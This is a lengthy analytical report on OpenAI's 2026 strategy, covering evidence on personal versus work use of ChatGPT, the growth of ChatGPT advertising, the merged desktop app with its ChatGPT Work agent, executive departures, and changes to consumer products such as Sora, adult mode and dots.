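OpenAI's own figures are the best evidence for this view. Since February 2026 the company has published Signals, a data series on free and paid personal accounts. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that the first release showed the share of messages about work falling steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes the balance between work and non-work messages in the first quarter as "in line with past trends".

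People are more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to complete a task or create something at work as they are outside it, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Outside work, they mostly ask for information or clarification. High-compute use depends on people handing tasks to ChatGPT, so most personal use is a poor starting point for it.

Signals continues a study by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. That study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total to more than 70%. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's website, dates the change from June 2024 to July 2025 and puts the later share at roughly 73%. Work messages more than tripled in that time, but other messages grew about eightfold.

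A language model labelled each sampled message as work or not, and by topic and purpose. The researchers did not read anyone's messages. The model could use up to ten earlier messages as context but had no information about the user's job. The team tested its instructions to the model by comparing the model's labels with human judgments of a public set of conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations, but the DeepLearning.AI summary gives it as 1.58 million messages from just over 1.1 million conversations, so OpenAI was probably counting messages.

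New users explain only part of the shift. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from groups of users who had signed up at the same time and whose use became more personal over time. This doesn't fit well with Friar's account that people start using ChatGPT at home and then take it to work.

The labels are imperfect. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical blog post by Thoughtful Technologist with the same title as the study, points out that a work conversation ending in "thanks" can be labeled personal, and reports an invented example in which this happened. Such errors could make the non-work share too high, but they do not easily explain why it rose by about 20 percentage points in a year.

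A bigger problem is that the data leave out company accounts and Codex. If an accountant's employer buys ChatGPT seats, she may move her spreadsheet work to the company account and keep asking about dinner on her personal one. The work share on personal accounts then falls, even if she uses ChatGPT for work more than before. So the study is strong evidence about how people used personal accounts, but much weaker evidence about whether they were using ChatGPT at work.

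The current non-work share is also unclear. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) cites a worldwide non-work share of 62.7% from Signals but doesn't name the month. That is about ten points below the July 2025 figure, but it may be an average over a longer period, so it doesn't establish that work use has recovered.

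Independent researchers have found a similar pattern. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations, ending in February 2026, from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use made up 55% to 64% in every country, and coursework was about as common as work. Over three years, the share of conversations in which people delegated a task did not grow, although the models improved greatly. The share in which people expressed feelings or opinions rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more. The participants did paid online micro-work and many were students, so a sample with more office workers would probably show more work use.

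By contrast, 61.1% of the Australian conversations that Ma and colleagues studied were related to work. But the researchers counted academic activity as work, and the participants got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their chats.

People do still have tasks to delegate. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) matched conversations from personal accounts with the types of task that clients post on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The researchers aimed to sample about 100,000 conversations from January 2025 to June 2026. After they removed schoolwork, unclear cases and conversations with no matching task, 36,896 remained, or about 37%. Some of those tasks were personal, and Simo's "productivity in general" could cover them too.

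OpenAI's managers may overestimate how many people want an agent because their own colleagues rely on agents so heavily. In June, Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported that Codex produced 99.8% of OpenAI employees' output tokens. Agents write far more text than chatbots, which inflates Codex's share, but few ChatGPT users work this way.

### An audience that rivals lack

In *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026), independent technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that OpenAI has no unique technology or product, and that its one clear lead is its user base. He also calls that base "a mile wide but an inch deep". Few users pay, and 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day.

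Dresser had described the gap between what models can do and what people do with them as an opportunity. Evans suspects that talking about this gap is a polite way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacks product-market fit, meaning a product that clearly meets a strong demand. He discusses advertising as a remedy. In a passage that Willison (2026) reprints, Evans explains that ads help cover the cost of serving the 90% or more of users who don't pay and, more importantly, could let OpenAI give those users its best and most expensive models, in the hope that they use ChatGPT more.

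Some evidence suggests that people use ChatGPT more over time even without a change of strategy. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up and had doubled the number of different tasks they had tried. But the data end in May, so only accounts opened in October and November 2025 had reached the six-month mark.

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, had "for years" wanted OpenAI to give up its enterprise business and focus on ChatGPT, but by December 2025 he had conceded the point, in a passage that Reece (2025) quotes. He still favoured advertising. RDCO's notes on his January column, *stratechery ads in chatgpt* (2026), summarise his view that ads were inevitable and overdue for a company whose computing costs rise with its revenue.

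Thompson has also argued that AI will affect businesses mainly through top-down implementation. Stratechery repeated this argument in May 2026, when OpenAI formed a company to install AI for customers. If he is right, managers will decide how their staff use AI at work, and how those staff use ChatGPT at home will matter less. OpenAI could then sell agents to companies and leave the everyday product largely as it is.

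The consumer audience could also protect OpenAI if AI models become interchangeable. Companies that buy models through an API can switch to a cheaper supplier, which pushes prices down. An audience that opens ChatGPT out of habit would still be valuable to advertisers. The newsletter Enterprise AI Trends defends ChatGPT's ads as a hedge against this risk and calls them the most important change in direct-response advertising since Google's AdWords. That comparison looks premature because the ad business had barely started.

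Habit may not keep people using ChatGPT for long, though. *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reported in February that ChatGPT's lead among individual users was shrinking. Web visits to ChatGPT rose 50% between January 2025 and January 2026, from 3.8 billion to 5.7 billion a month, according to Similarweb figures in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Lead Is Contracting as AI Competition Intensifies* (2026). Visits to Gemini rose more than sevenfold, from 268 million to 2 billion. ChatGPT still gained slightly more visits than Gemini, but its share of the two services' combined visits fell from 93% to 74%.

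Google can also wait to make money from Gemini, because its other products bring in plenty. The Gemini app still had no official ads in spring 2026, according to Coinlive. Meta has the same advantage, and it can offer people an assistant through its several social networks. If OpenAI neglected the free version of ChatGPT, its users could leave without having to cancel a subscription.

Big Technology, however, argued in the spring that consumer AI might be reaching a plateau. OpenAI had missed its goal of a billion users by the end of 2025, and by outside estimates, daily chatbot use overall had stopped growing. ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users by August, but slower growth still strengthens the case for earning more from each user. Advertising is one way to do that without changing what people use ChatGPT for.

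### How OpenAI places the ads

In February, OpenAI began testing labelled ads that appear below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the ads run on separate systems from the model that writes the answers. ChatGPT has no access to the ads by default, but a user can share one with it and ask questions.

The ad system selects ads based on the conversation, the advertiser's text and web page, and the kind of audience the advertiser wants. Users can stop it from using their other chats and saved memories, but they will still see ads that fit the current conversation. Personalized ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

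In February, OpenAI said it would put the ad most relevant to the chat first. Its later rules also consider other factors, including how much each advertiser bids. This is common in online advertising, but it gives OpenAI a reason to favor a slightly less relevant ad from a company that pays more.

OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about sensitive topics such as personal health, mental health and politics, and it does not accept political ads. It also does not show ads to accounts that it knows or predicts belong to people under 18. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

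ChatGPT's ad business spread quickly. OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and by 11 August it had launched ads in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. On 31 August it opened its self-service buying system to advertisers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, counted 63 countries where companies could advertise by 24 September, up from one in April. OpenAI also began testing multi-picture ads that appear while ChatGPT makes an image.

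### What the ads earn

Annualized advertising revenue was above $100 million in late March and reached $1 billion by the end of August, less than 200 days after launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early December, Friar said it had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on 30 November. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that the $3 billion figure may reflect a seasonal peak.

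The table divides these amounts by 900 million weekly users in March and by one billion after that.

| Period in 2026 | Annualized ad revenue | Per weekly user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $0.1 billion | $0.11 |
| End of August | $1 billion | $1 |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | $2 |
| After Cyber Monday | $3 billion | $3 |

Google earns far more per user. Its advertising revenue was $77.25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Coinlive, or about $309 billion a year at that pace. Even on a generous assumption of five billion users, that is about $62 a year from each, roughly 60 times what OpenAI earned per user in August and 20 times its holiday rate.

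The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. Google has sold ads for more than two decades and shows them in search, on YouTube and on other websites. OpenAI had only just started selling ads in most countries, and users on Plus and above see none, although the vast majority of its audience is on the free and Go tiers. OpenAI therefore earned more per person who saw ads than the table suggests.

In its long-term forecast, OpenAI assumes it can close much of the gap. It reportedly told investors to expect advertising revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, when it hoped to have 2.75 billion weekly users. The 2030 figure works out to about $36 per user. Advertising revenue was growing very fast but was still well behind the 2026 target. If it grew steadily between the reported figures and stayed at the $3 billion annual rate through December, the 2026 total would be about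 $0.9 billion.

Ads also made up only about 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue in August, nearly $1 billion of an annualized $40 billion, according to TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*.

Accounts differ on whether ChatGPT ads work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn in late August, several days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion rate, that they saw no results from the ads. The ads are working, according to a summary on Stratechery's *Digital Assistants* page. Revenue doesn't yet show whether they work, because companies often buy a new kind of advertising just to test it. Whether those companies renew their budgets in 2027 will be better evidence.

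### The risk to trust

People tell ChatGPT things they would not tell a search engine or a shop. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey in which 47% of users had used ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, 35% for personal finances, 27% for mental health support and 13% for legal guidance. OpenAI's rules keep ads away from conversations about health but do not list debts or legal trouble as sensitive topics. Someone who asks how to handle an overdue loan could be an attractive target for a lender.

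Anthropic has promised to keep its chatbot free of ads. It also mocked OpenAI's advertising plan in its first Super Bowl campaign, according to *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (Yang, 2026), an article on the Chinese site DoNews. Anthropic has an interest in drawing this contrast because it earns most of its money from businesses and can give up advertising at little cost.

OpenAI replies that advertisers cannot influence answers or see conversations, and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads. It did not publish the metrics, and the test had been running for only about six weeks in one country. People can also dislike an ad without dismissing it.

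The privacy promise is narrower than it may sound, because OpenAI's own system still uses the chats to choose ads. It may satisfy users who don't want other companies reading their conversations, but it won't satisfy those who object to anyone profiting from them.

The promise about answers is more important and harder for outsiders to check. No available evidence suggests that OpenAI has broken it. But if advertising grows from a fortieth of revenue to a large part of it, OpenAI will gain more from answers that lead people toward a purchase, even if no advertiser has access to the model. If outside researchers regularly compared answers from accounts with and without ads, their results would be more reassuring than OpenAI's own statements.

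### How far OpenAI can do both

OpenAI could evidently build an advertising business at this stage without giving up its plans for work tools, even though the two compete for some of the same staff. Altman put off advertising in December 2025 to free people to work on ChatGPT itself, but the ad business grew about thirtyfold between March and December 2026, while OpenAI was concentrating on coding and business customers. This was possible partly because much of the growth came from expanding to new countries and letting advertisers buy ads themselves.

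Computing is the harder constraint. A short answer with an ad below it needs few chips, so ads can plausibly pay for the way most people already use ChatGPT, but they cannot pay for much more. A Plus subscriber brings in $240 a year, as much as 240 users did through advertising in August or 80 at the holiday rate. If free users also adopted agents, Evans' idea of giving them the most powerful models would cost OpenAI money for years before ads could cover it.

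People who upgrade to Plus stop seeing ads, and they are probably among the users advertisers most want to reach. Whether OpenAI gains from an upgrade therefore depends on the lost ad revenue as well as the cost of heavier use.

Personal use can also hurt OpenAI's sales to businesses. Axios points out that people who used their own ChatGPT accounts for work often persuaded their employers to buy the more expensive version. If these users start to think of ChatGPT as a tool for recipes and personal advice, OpenAI may have a larger audience to sell to advertisers but fewer people recommending ChatGPT at work.

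## How the plan was carried out: products and managers

OpenAI released its merged desktop application on 9 July 2026, less than four months after the Journal reported on Simo's memo. On the same day, Simo announced that she was giving up her full-time job because of illness. Greg Brockman had been running the company's products since she went on leave in April.

### What the merger changed in practice

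Before July, ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas were separate desktop programs. Someone who planned an app in ChatGPT and wanted Codex to build it usually had to copy the plan across. The new application has a Chat mode for quick questions, a Codex mode for programming and a built-in web browser.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduces ChatGPT Work, a new mode in which an agent can work on a project for hours and produce spreadsheets, slides, documents and small websites. On a desktop computer, the agent can open the user's files and, through a feature named Computer Use, click and type in other programs.

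OpenAI built ChatGPT Work on Codex, as Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Work and GPT-5.6* notes. By July, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, more than 1 million of whom used it for work other than software development. So OpenAI already had some evidence that people outside programming wanted an agent, though Brockman had admitted in April that Codex was hard for them to use.

The merger changed less about accounts and history. ChatGPT subscriptions already covered Codex, so subscribers did not need a new account. According to release notes OpenAI published after the launch, Chat and Work conversations appear in one list, while Codex has a separate view and history. Work conversations that run in the cloud are available on both the user's computer and phone, but local ones stay on the computer.

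### An office task from request to result

OpenAI advises new users to start with a task they know well, such as analysing a month-end budget variance to find out where a company spent more or less than planned, and why.

Suppose Maria does the accounts for a furniture maker that overspent by $40,000 in June. She opens the desktop app, chooses Work and connects Google Drive and Slack through plugins, which let ChatGPT read information and take actions in other services. She asks for a spreadsheet that explains the overspend and three slides for Thursday's meeting, laid out like last month's.

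ChatGPT splits the request into steps. It finds the budget in Google Drive and a file of payments on Maria's computer, then writes and runs a short program to match them line by line. Timber accounts for most of the difference. In Slack it finds a message from a buyer about an urgent order of oak, and it opens the supplier's website in the built-in browser to check the price. Maria can follow each step, answer questions or tell it to look somewhere else. She can also require it to ask for her approval before it sends the slides to her manager.

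She ends up with a spreadsheet and slides, and she can schedule the same task for every month. But she still has to check the result, because a wrong explanation of the overspend would look as tidy on a slide as the right one. This is a good reason to follow OpenAI's advice to begin with familiar work.

The task also uses more of Maria's allowance than a chat would, because ChatGPT Work has the same usage rules as Codex and harder jobs count for more. Administrators at large organisations can set spending limits. If Maria ran such tasks every day, she would be the kind of high-compute user that Simo described in March.

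OpenAI says its finance team cut month-end closing and forecasting from days to hours, and that one of its salespeople had a trial version of a customer's project ready within 24 hours instead of several weeks. The head of enterprise marketing at Zapier, a software company, credited ChatGPT Work with revealing "seven figures in potential sales", though those sales may never happen. OpenAI chose these examples for a launch, so they illustrate what the agent can do when it works well but not how often it fails.

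### From the March plan to the July release

In March, OpenAI planned to merge the three products in stages and on desktop computers only. The phone version of ChatGPT would stay as it was, according to The Keyword.

Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* reports that OpenAI began laying the groundwork in April and connected Codex to phones in May. In early June, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to redesign ChatGPT to include partner services such as the design tool Canva and the travel site Booking.com. People book holidays as well as business trips, so the redesign was evidently not meant only for offices.

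Around the same time, *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push* (Harvey, 2026) linked the merger to Altman's December 2025 code red. The link is rather loose, since the code red was mainly about improving ChatGPT itself.

When OpenAI released the merged application in July, most of the connected services it named were for office work, such as Slack, Microsoft Teams, SharePoint and Salesforce. Its examples did not include Canva or Booking.com, though the plugin directory may well have.

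The biggest departure from the March plan was that the phone app changed, at least for some customers. ChatGPT Work reached phones and the web on launch day for Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers, and OpenAI promised it to Plus and Business customers within a few days. Users could start a task on a phone and continue it later at a desk.

On desktop, OpenAI offered Chat, Work and Codex on every plan, including the free one. The free and Go plans did not get Work on phones or the web, and *ChatGPT Work*, a later OpenAI product page, still omits them from its list. Most ChatGPT users are on those two plans, and those who used only a phone could not try the agent that was supposed to achieve Simo's aim of making ChatGPT a tool for work.

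OpenAI also handled the three original programs in different ways:

| Program before July | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Codex app | Became the new ChatGPT desktop app through an ordinary update |
| ChatGPT desktop app | Continued under the name ChatGPT Classic |
| Atlas browser | OpenAI began to retire it and put a different browser inside the new app |

The superapp grew out of the coding program more than the chat program. Developers could keep the Codex logo as its icon and have it open in the Codex view. OpenAI said the new browser features drew on what it had learned from Atlas. James Sun, who had worked on Atlas, said the target date for ending it was 9 August. Until then, a user could still have the new application, ChatGPT Classic and Atlas on the same computer.

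### The new model behind it

OpenAI released ChatGPT Work together with GPT-5.6, a new family of models. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) describes Sol as the most powerful version and Luna as the fastest, with Terra in between for everyday work. Sol also has an "ultra" mode, in which it works harder on a task and can delegate parts of it.

A better model especially helps agents because mistakes add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never notices its errors would finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed about 82% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, since real agents can often catch and correct their own errors, but they show how a small improvement in the model might make an agent reliable enough for work such as accounting.

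In its launch announcement, OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 as a whole and did not say which version handles which task. Presumably Sol mattered most for the hardest jobs, and Terra was enough for many ordinary ones.

OpenAI had first released GPT-5.6 in stages at the US government's request, and it is unclear whether this also delayed ChatGPT Work. By the time of the later product page, ChatGPT Work was running on a newer model, GPT-6, whose most capable tier is Astra.

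### Simo's leave and her title

Simo told staff on 3 April that she would take several weeks of medical leave after a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), a chronic condition that affects heart rate, blood flow and energy. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) quotes her note, in which she said she had put off medical tests and new treatments to concentrate on the job and had "pushed a little too far". On 2 April, she had announced that OpenAI was buying the talk show TBPN, even though the company was trying to give up side quests.

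Brockman took over the product organisation, including the superapp. He had already been overseeing the product overhaul since March. Sarah Friar, Denise Dresser and chief strategy officer Jason Kwon divided the business side between them.

The same memo moved Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, to special projects, including a possible joint venture with private equity firms to distribute OpenAI's technology. Dresser took on most of Lightcap's duties while remaining chief revenue officer. Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, stepped down to recover from cancer, and Gary Briggs, who had held the same job at Meta, filled in for her.

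Reports from April onwards disagree about Simo's title. Axios called her CEO of applications on 25 March and head of AGI (artificial general intelligence) deployment on 3 April. AGI is AI that can match or surpass people at most tasks. In April, The Decoder called her chief executive of a newly created "AGI Deployment" division. In July, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's CEO Of Applications Fidji Simo To Step Down Amid Health Struggles* used the old title in the headline and the new one in the summary.

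Most likely OpenAI changed her title around the beginning of April and some outlets kept using the old one. Her job stayed much the same, since the duties Brockman took over from her in April still included ChatGPT and the other products.

### The departures of April and the May reorganisation

Three more managers announced on 17 April that they were leaving: Kevin Weil, who ran the OpenAI for Science project; Bill Peebles, who led Sora; and Srinivas Narayanan, chief technology officer for business applications. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) covers Weil's and Peebles's departures.

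Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI was moving the science project's work into its model, product and infrastructure groups. Prism, a research tool that Weil's team had developed, went to the Codex team. OpenAI was closing or breaking up the projects that Peebles and Weil had led, which fits the March plan, but that alone does not show why either man left. Narayanan, by contrast, worked on business software, which OpenAI wanted more of.

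In May, OpenAI formally put Brockman in charge of products and began to combine ChatGPT, Codex and the API in one platform for agents. The March plan had left out the API. Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts Greg Brockman in Charge of Product* lists four groups under him. Thibault Sottiaux led the core product and platform, Ashley Alexander led consumer products, and Vijaye Raji led infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth. Nick Turley, who had been head of ChatGPT, moved to the fourth group, enterprise customers.

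Turley's move is a fairly clear sign of where OpenAI wanted its experienced people. Still, consumer products kept their own group, so the company had probably not decided to serve only businesses. OpenAI said Simo had worked on the reorganisation with Brockman while she was on leave.

Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, left in June, five months after returning to OpenAI. The company was also hiring for its business push. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists the marketing chief of the software company ServiceNow and the head of Google Cloud's partner programmes among the hires.

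### Simo's departure and Brockman's wider role

By July, Simo had been away for three months. In her message of 9 July, she said her recovery would be longer and more complicated than she had expected. She became a part-time adviser. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* that OpenAI would divide her duties three ways.

Brockman kept the ChatGPT product business, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). He also took over the revenue organisation, which sells OpenAI's products, so he now supervised both the making and selling of the work tools. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a source who said Brockman was meeting more customers and teams than ever and hoped to build a leadership group that could overtake Anthropic among businesses.

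### Lightcap, Dresser and Rajic

Lightcap announced on 11 August that he was leaving to "start something new". He joined in 2018 and was chief financial officer before becoming chief operating officer. *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) described his exit as the most significant of the year because he had set up so many of the company's departments, including finance, legal and sales. Lightcap did not name his new venture, and he said he still believed in OpenAI.

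Two days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that Dresser would leave "to pursue other opportunities" and that Dali Rajic would replace her as chief revenue officer. Dresser gave the same reason on LinkedIn and wrote that she had "made the difficult decision to leave OpenAI" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence*, 2026).

However, according to a later report, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*, Brockman called Dresser in August, eight months into her job, to tell her that her time at the company was ending. If this is right, the decision was not entirely hers. The polite wording of the announcements does not rule this out, and the reason they gave is weak evidence either way, because companies seldom say publicly that they have pushed out a senior manager.

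Another unnamed source told Axios that people saw the summer's departures as a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". It would be unfair to apply this to everyone who left, since Simo had a serious illness that she had been open about since before she joined OpenAI. Brockman said Dresser was replaced because the way OpenAI deploys its technology was changing quickly and Rajic would make its sales work more repeatable.

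Rajic had been president and chief operating officer of Wiz, a cybersecurity company that Google bought in 2026. *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer?* (Forlini, 2026) describes the strict sales method he is known for. Before counting on a deal, his salespeople check eight things about it, such as who controls the customer's budget and which competitors are involved. He also tracks early signs of how new salespeople are doing, including how many first meetings they arrange, and moves weak performers out quickly. The aim is predictable revenue, which is useful to a company that wants to sell shares.

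He took over a commercial organisation of about 1,200 people in the last week of August. Current and former employees told Forlini that constant change there had been exhausting. Kaylin Voss, who ran sales in the Americas, was also leaving after five months to return to Salesforce. An OpenAI spokesperson said the turnover was similar to that at other fast-growing companies. But large customers often take months to decide on a purchase, so frequent changes of manager may have made it harder for OpenAI to win them.

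### Changes outside products and sales

Several people responsible for safety and ethics also left over the summer, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Their work had little to do with merging ChatGPT and Codex, so counting their exits as part of the productivity plan would require better evidence.

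OpenAI took much longer to fill its top communications job. Hannah Wong left it in January, and Chris Lehane filled in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*, reported on 3 November that Hazelbaker would start in early December and answer to Brockman. Hazelbaker had turned the job down in the spring.

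## What changed for people who use ChatGPT outside work

While OpenAI was merging its applications and replacing its managers, people who used ChatGPT outside work lost a video app and did not get the adult mode they were waiting for. They got better tools for comparing products, and Plus and Pro subscribers also got an assistant that could help with household chores. ChatGPT grew from more than 900 million weekly users in February to 1.2 billion by the end of September.

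### What happened to the personal products

Six personal products were in some doubt between Altman's code red of December 2025 and the end of March 2026.

| Product | March 2026 | By early December 2026 | Link to the focus on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora video app | OpenAI announced its closure | Closed | OpenAI and the Journal both made one |
| Adult mode | OpenAI put it on hold | Still no launch date in September | OpenAI made one, but it had other reasons too |
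| Checkout inside ChatGPT | OpenAI removed it | OpenAI was adding other shopping features | The removal came before Simo's speech |
| Pulse assistant | Among the projects Altman had delayed | Dots, a newer assistant, did similar work | The delay dates from the code red |
| ChatGPT Health | About two months old | No reported closure | Only a guess by Tech Brew |
| Hardware device | In development | Apparently not yet on sale | Altman denied a rumour that he might close the project |

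Sora was the biggest loss, because people were already using it. OpenAI's public announcement on 24 March mentioned only the app. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026), citing the Journal, reports that Altman told staff the same day that the company would close every product using its video models. The Journal described the closure as one of several steps to refocus on business and coding before a possible IPO.

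OpenAI gave a similar but shorter explanation. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) mentioned focus and growing demand for compute, and said the research team would work on simulating the physical world for robots. Cost alone might have been enough reason to shut Sora down. Forbes estimated that Sora cost $15 million a day to run, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026), which also quotes an executive who called the spending "completely unsustainable".

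Closing Sora ended a partnership with Disney. In December 2025, Disney had agreed to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI and to license characters such as Mickey Mouse and Cinderella for three years so that people could put them in their own videos. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal consisted entirely of stock warrants (rights to buy shares), with no cash licence fee. According to The Decoder, Disney told the Hollywood Reporter that it respected OpenAI's decision and would keep working with AI platforms.

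In October 2025, Altman said the adult mode would launch that December, but OpenAI then postponed it to early 2026. In late March, the company put it on hold indefinitely. TechSpot reported that OpenAI gave the same reason it had given for Sora, that it was refocusing on other products.

OpenAI's focus on work was probably only part of the reason it delayed erotic ChatGPT, since any of several other problems could have held up the launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, describes engineers who struggled to stop the models from also producing illegal scenarios. OpenAI's advisers warned about unhealthy emotional attachments, and some investors saw "relatively small upside" in the feature. The system for estimating users' ages was wrong about one time in ten. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT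 avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the project still had no launch date and that the old restrictions remained in force.

Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed Instant Checkout, its tool for buying products inside ChatGPT, on 4 March. That was before Simo's speech. Few shops had adopted the tool. According to TechRound, the president of Shopify, which runs online stores for a huge number of merchants, said only about a dozen of them were using such tools.

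OpenAI moved payment to connected apps, as Landymore reported for Futurism, and put more effort into helping people choose products. A shopper could now upload a photo of a lamp, give a budget and compare similar lamps side by side, according to Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026). In November, the company announced a feature called Businesses in ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *Product News and Updates* illustrates with a shopping cart and a storefront.

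OpenAI also seems to have returned to payments. *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (Song, 2026), an article on the Korean site Wikitree, covers a ChatGPT Wallet. It puts AI's share of Black Friday payments at less than 1%. If so few people were buying things inside a chatbot nine months later, few can have missed being able to do so.

### From Pulse to dots

Altman's code red memo had delayed Pulse, and it is unclear what happened to Pulse after that. But by the end of the year, OpenAI was selling a more ambitious assistant. It introduced agents that take on continuing responsibilities at its developer conference on 29 September, and extended its "dots" to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December.

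OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives mostly household examples. A dot can detect that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check whether the shop matches prices, and ask for approval before requesting a refund. It can also watch several websites for a suitable apartment or question an unexpected rise in an internet bill.

Such chores fit Simo's "productivity in general", so the focus on work may have helped some private users after all.

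Most private users did not get a dot, however. Dots are available on Plus, Pro and the business plans, but OpenAI does not list the free or Go plans. Song adds that only Pro subscribers can text a dot, and that users cannot delete its memories one at a time. The memory limitation is awkward because the assistant reads people's bills.

Free users received more limited versions of the new tools. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), from August they could keep three scheduled tasks, each running at most once a day. For instance, someone could ask for a list of local concerts every Friday. Plus and Pro subscribers could also have ChatGPT respond whenever a particular kind of email arrived.

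There was less disruption to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January (Mordecai, 2026). Altman's memo had delayed agents for health a month earlier, so the delay was either short or did not apply to this feature. Gizmodo mentioned rumours in March of earbuds designed with Jony Ive, but private users did not lose a device, because the earbuds had never been on sale.

### Users and subscribers

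If OpenAI's focus on work had driven away its mass audience, the company's own count of weekly users should have fallen or at least grown more slowly.

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| 27 February 2026 | More than 900 million |
| April 2026 | 910 million |
| 31 July 2026 | More than 1 billion |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion |
| 2 December 2026 | More than 1.2 billion |

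*출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (Moon, 2026), from the Korean outlet iNews24, attributes ChatGPT's slow growth from 900 million to a billion users to competition from Google and Anthropic. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) also cites reports that competition had slowed growth. But the slowdown started before March. ChatGPT gained 20 to 25 million weekly users a month between October and February, and about 20 million a month from then until the end of July.

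Growth then sped up sharply, with roughly 200 million more users in two months. The September figure may cover more than ChatGPT, because OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". OpenAI gave nearly the same figure in December, but it rounds these numbers so heavily that ChatGPT could have gained tens of millions of users in the autumn without any visible change.

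*OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in early December OpenAI still planned to get more people using ChatGPT outside work, though a new internal memo ranked revenue above weekly users.

The number of people who pay rose faster than the number of weekly users. OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers in February and more than 100 million in December, an apparent rise from 5.6% of weekly users to 8.3%. Part of this rise comes from a change in what OpenAI counted. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the February figure covered only personal plans, while the December figure includes business plans.

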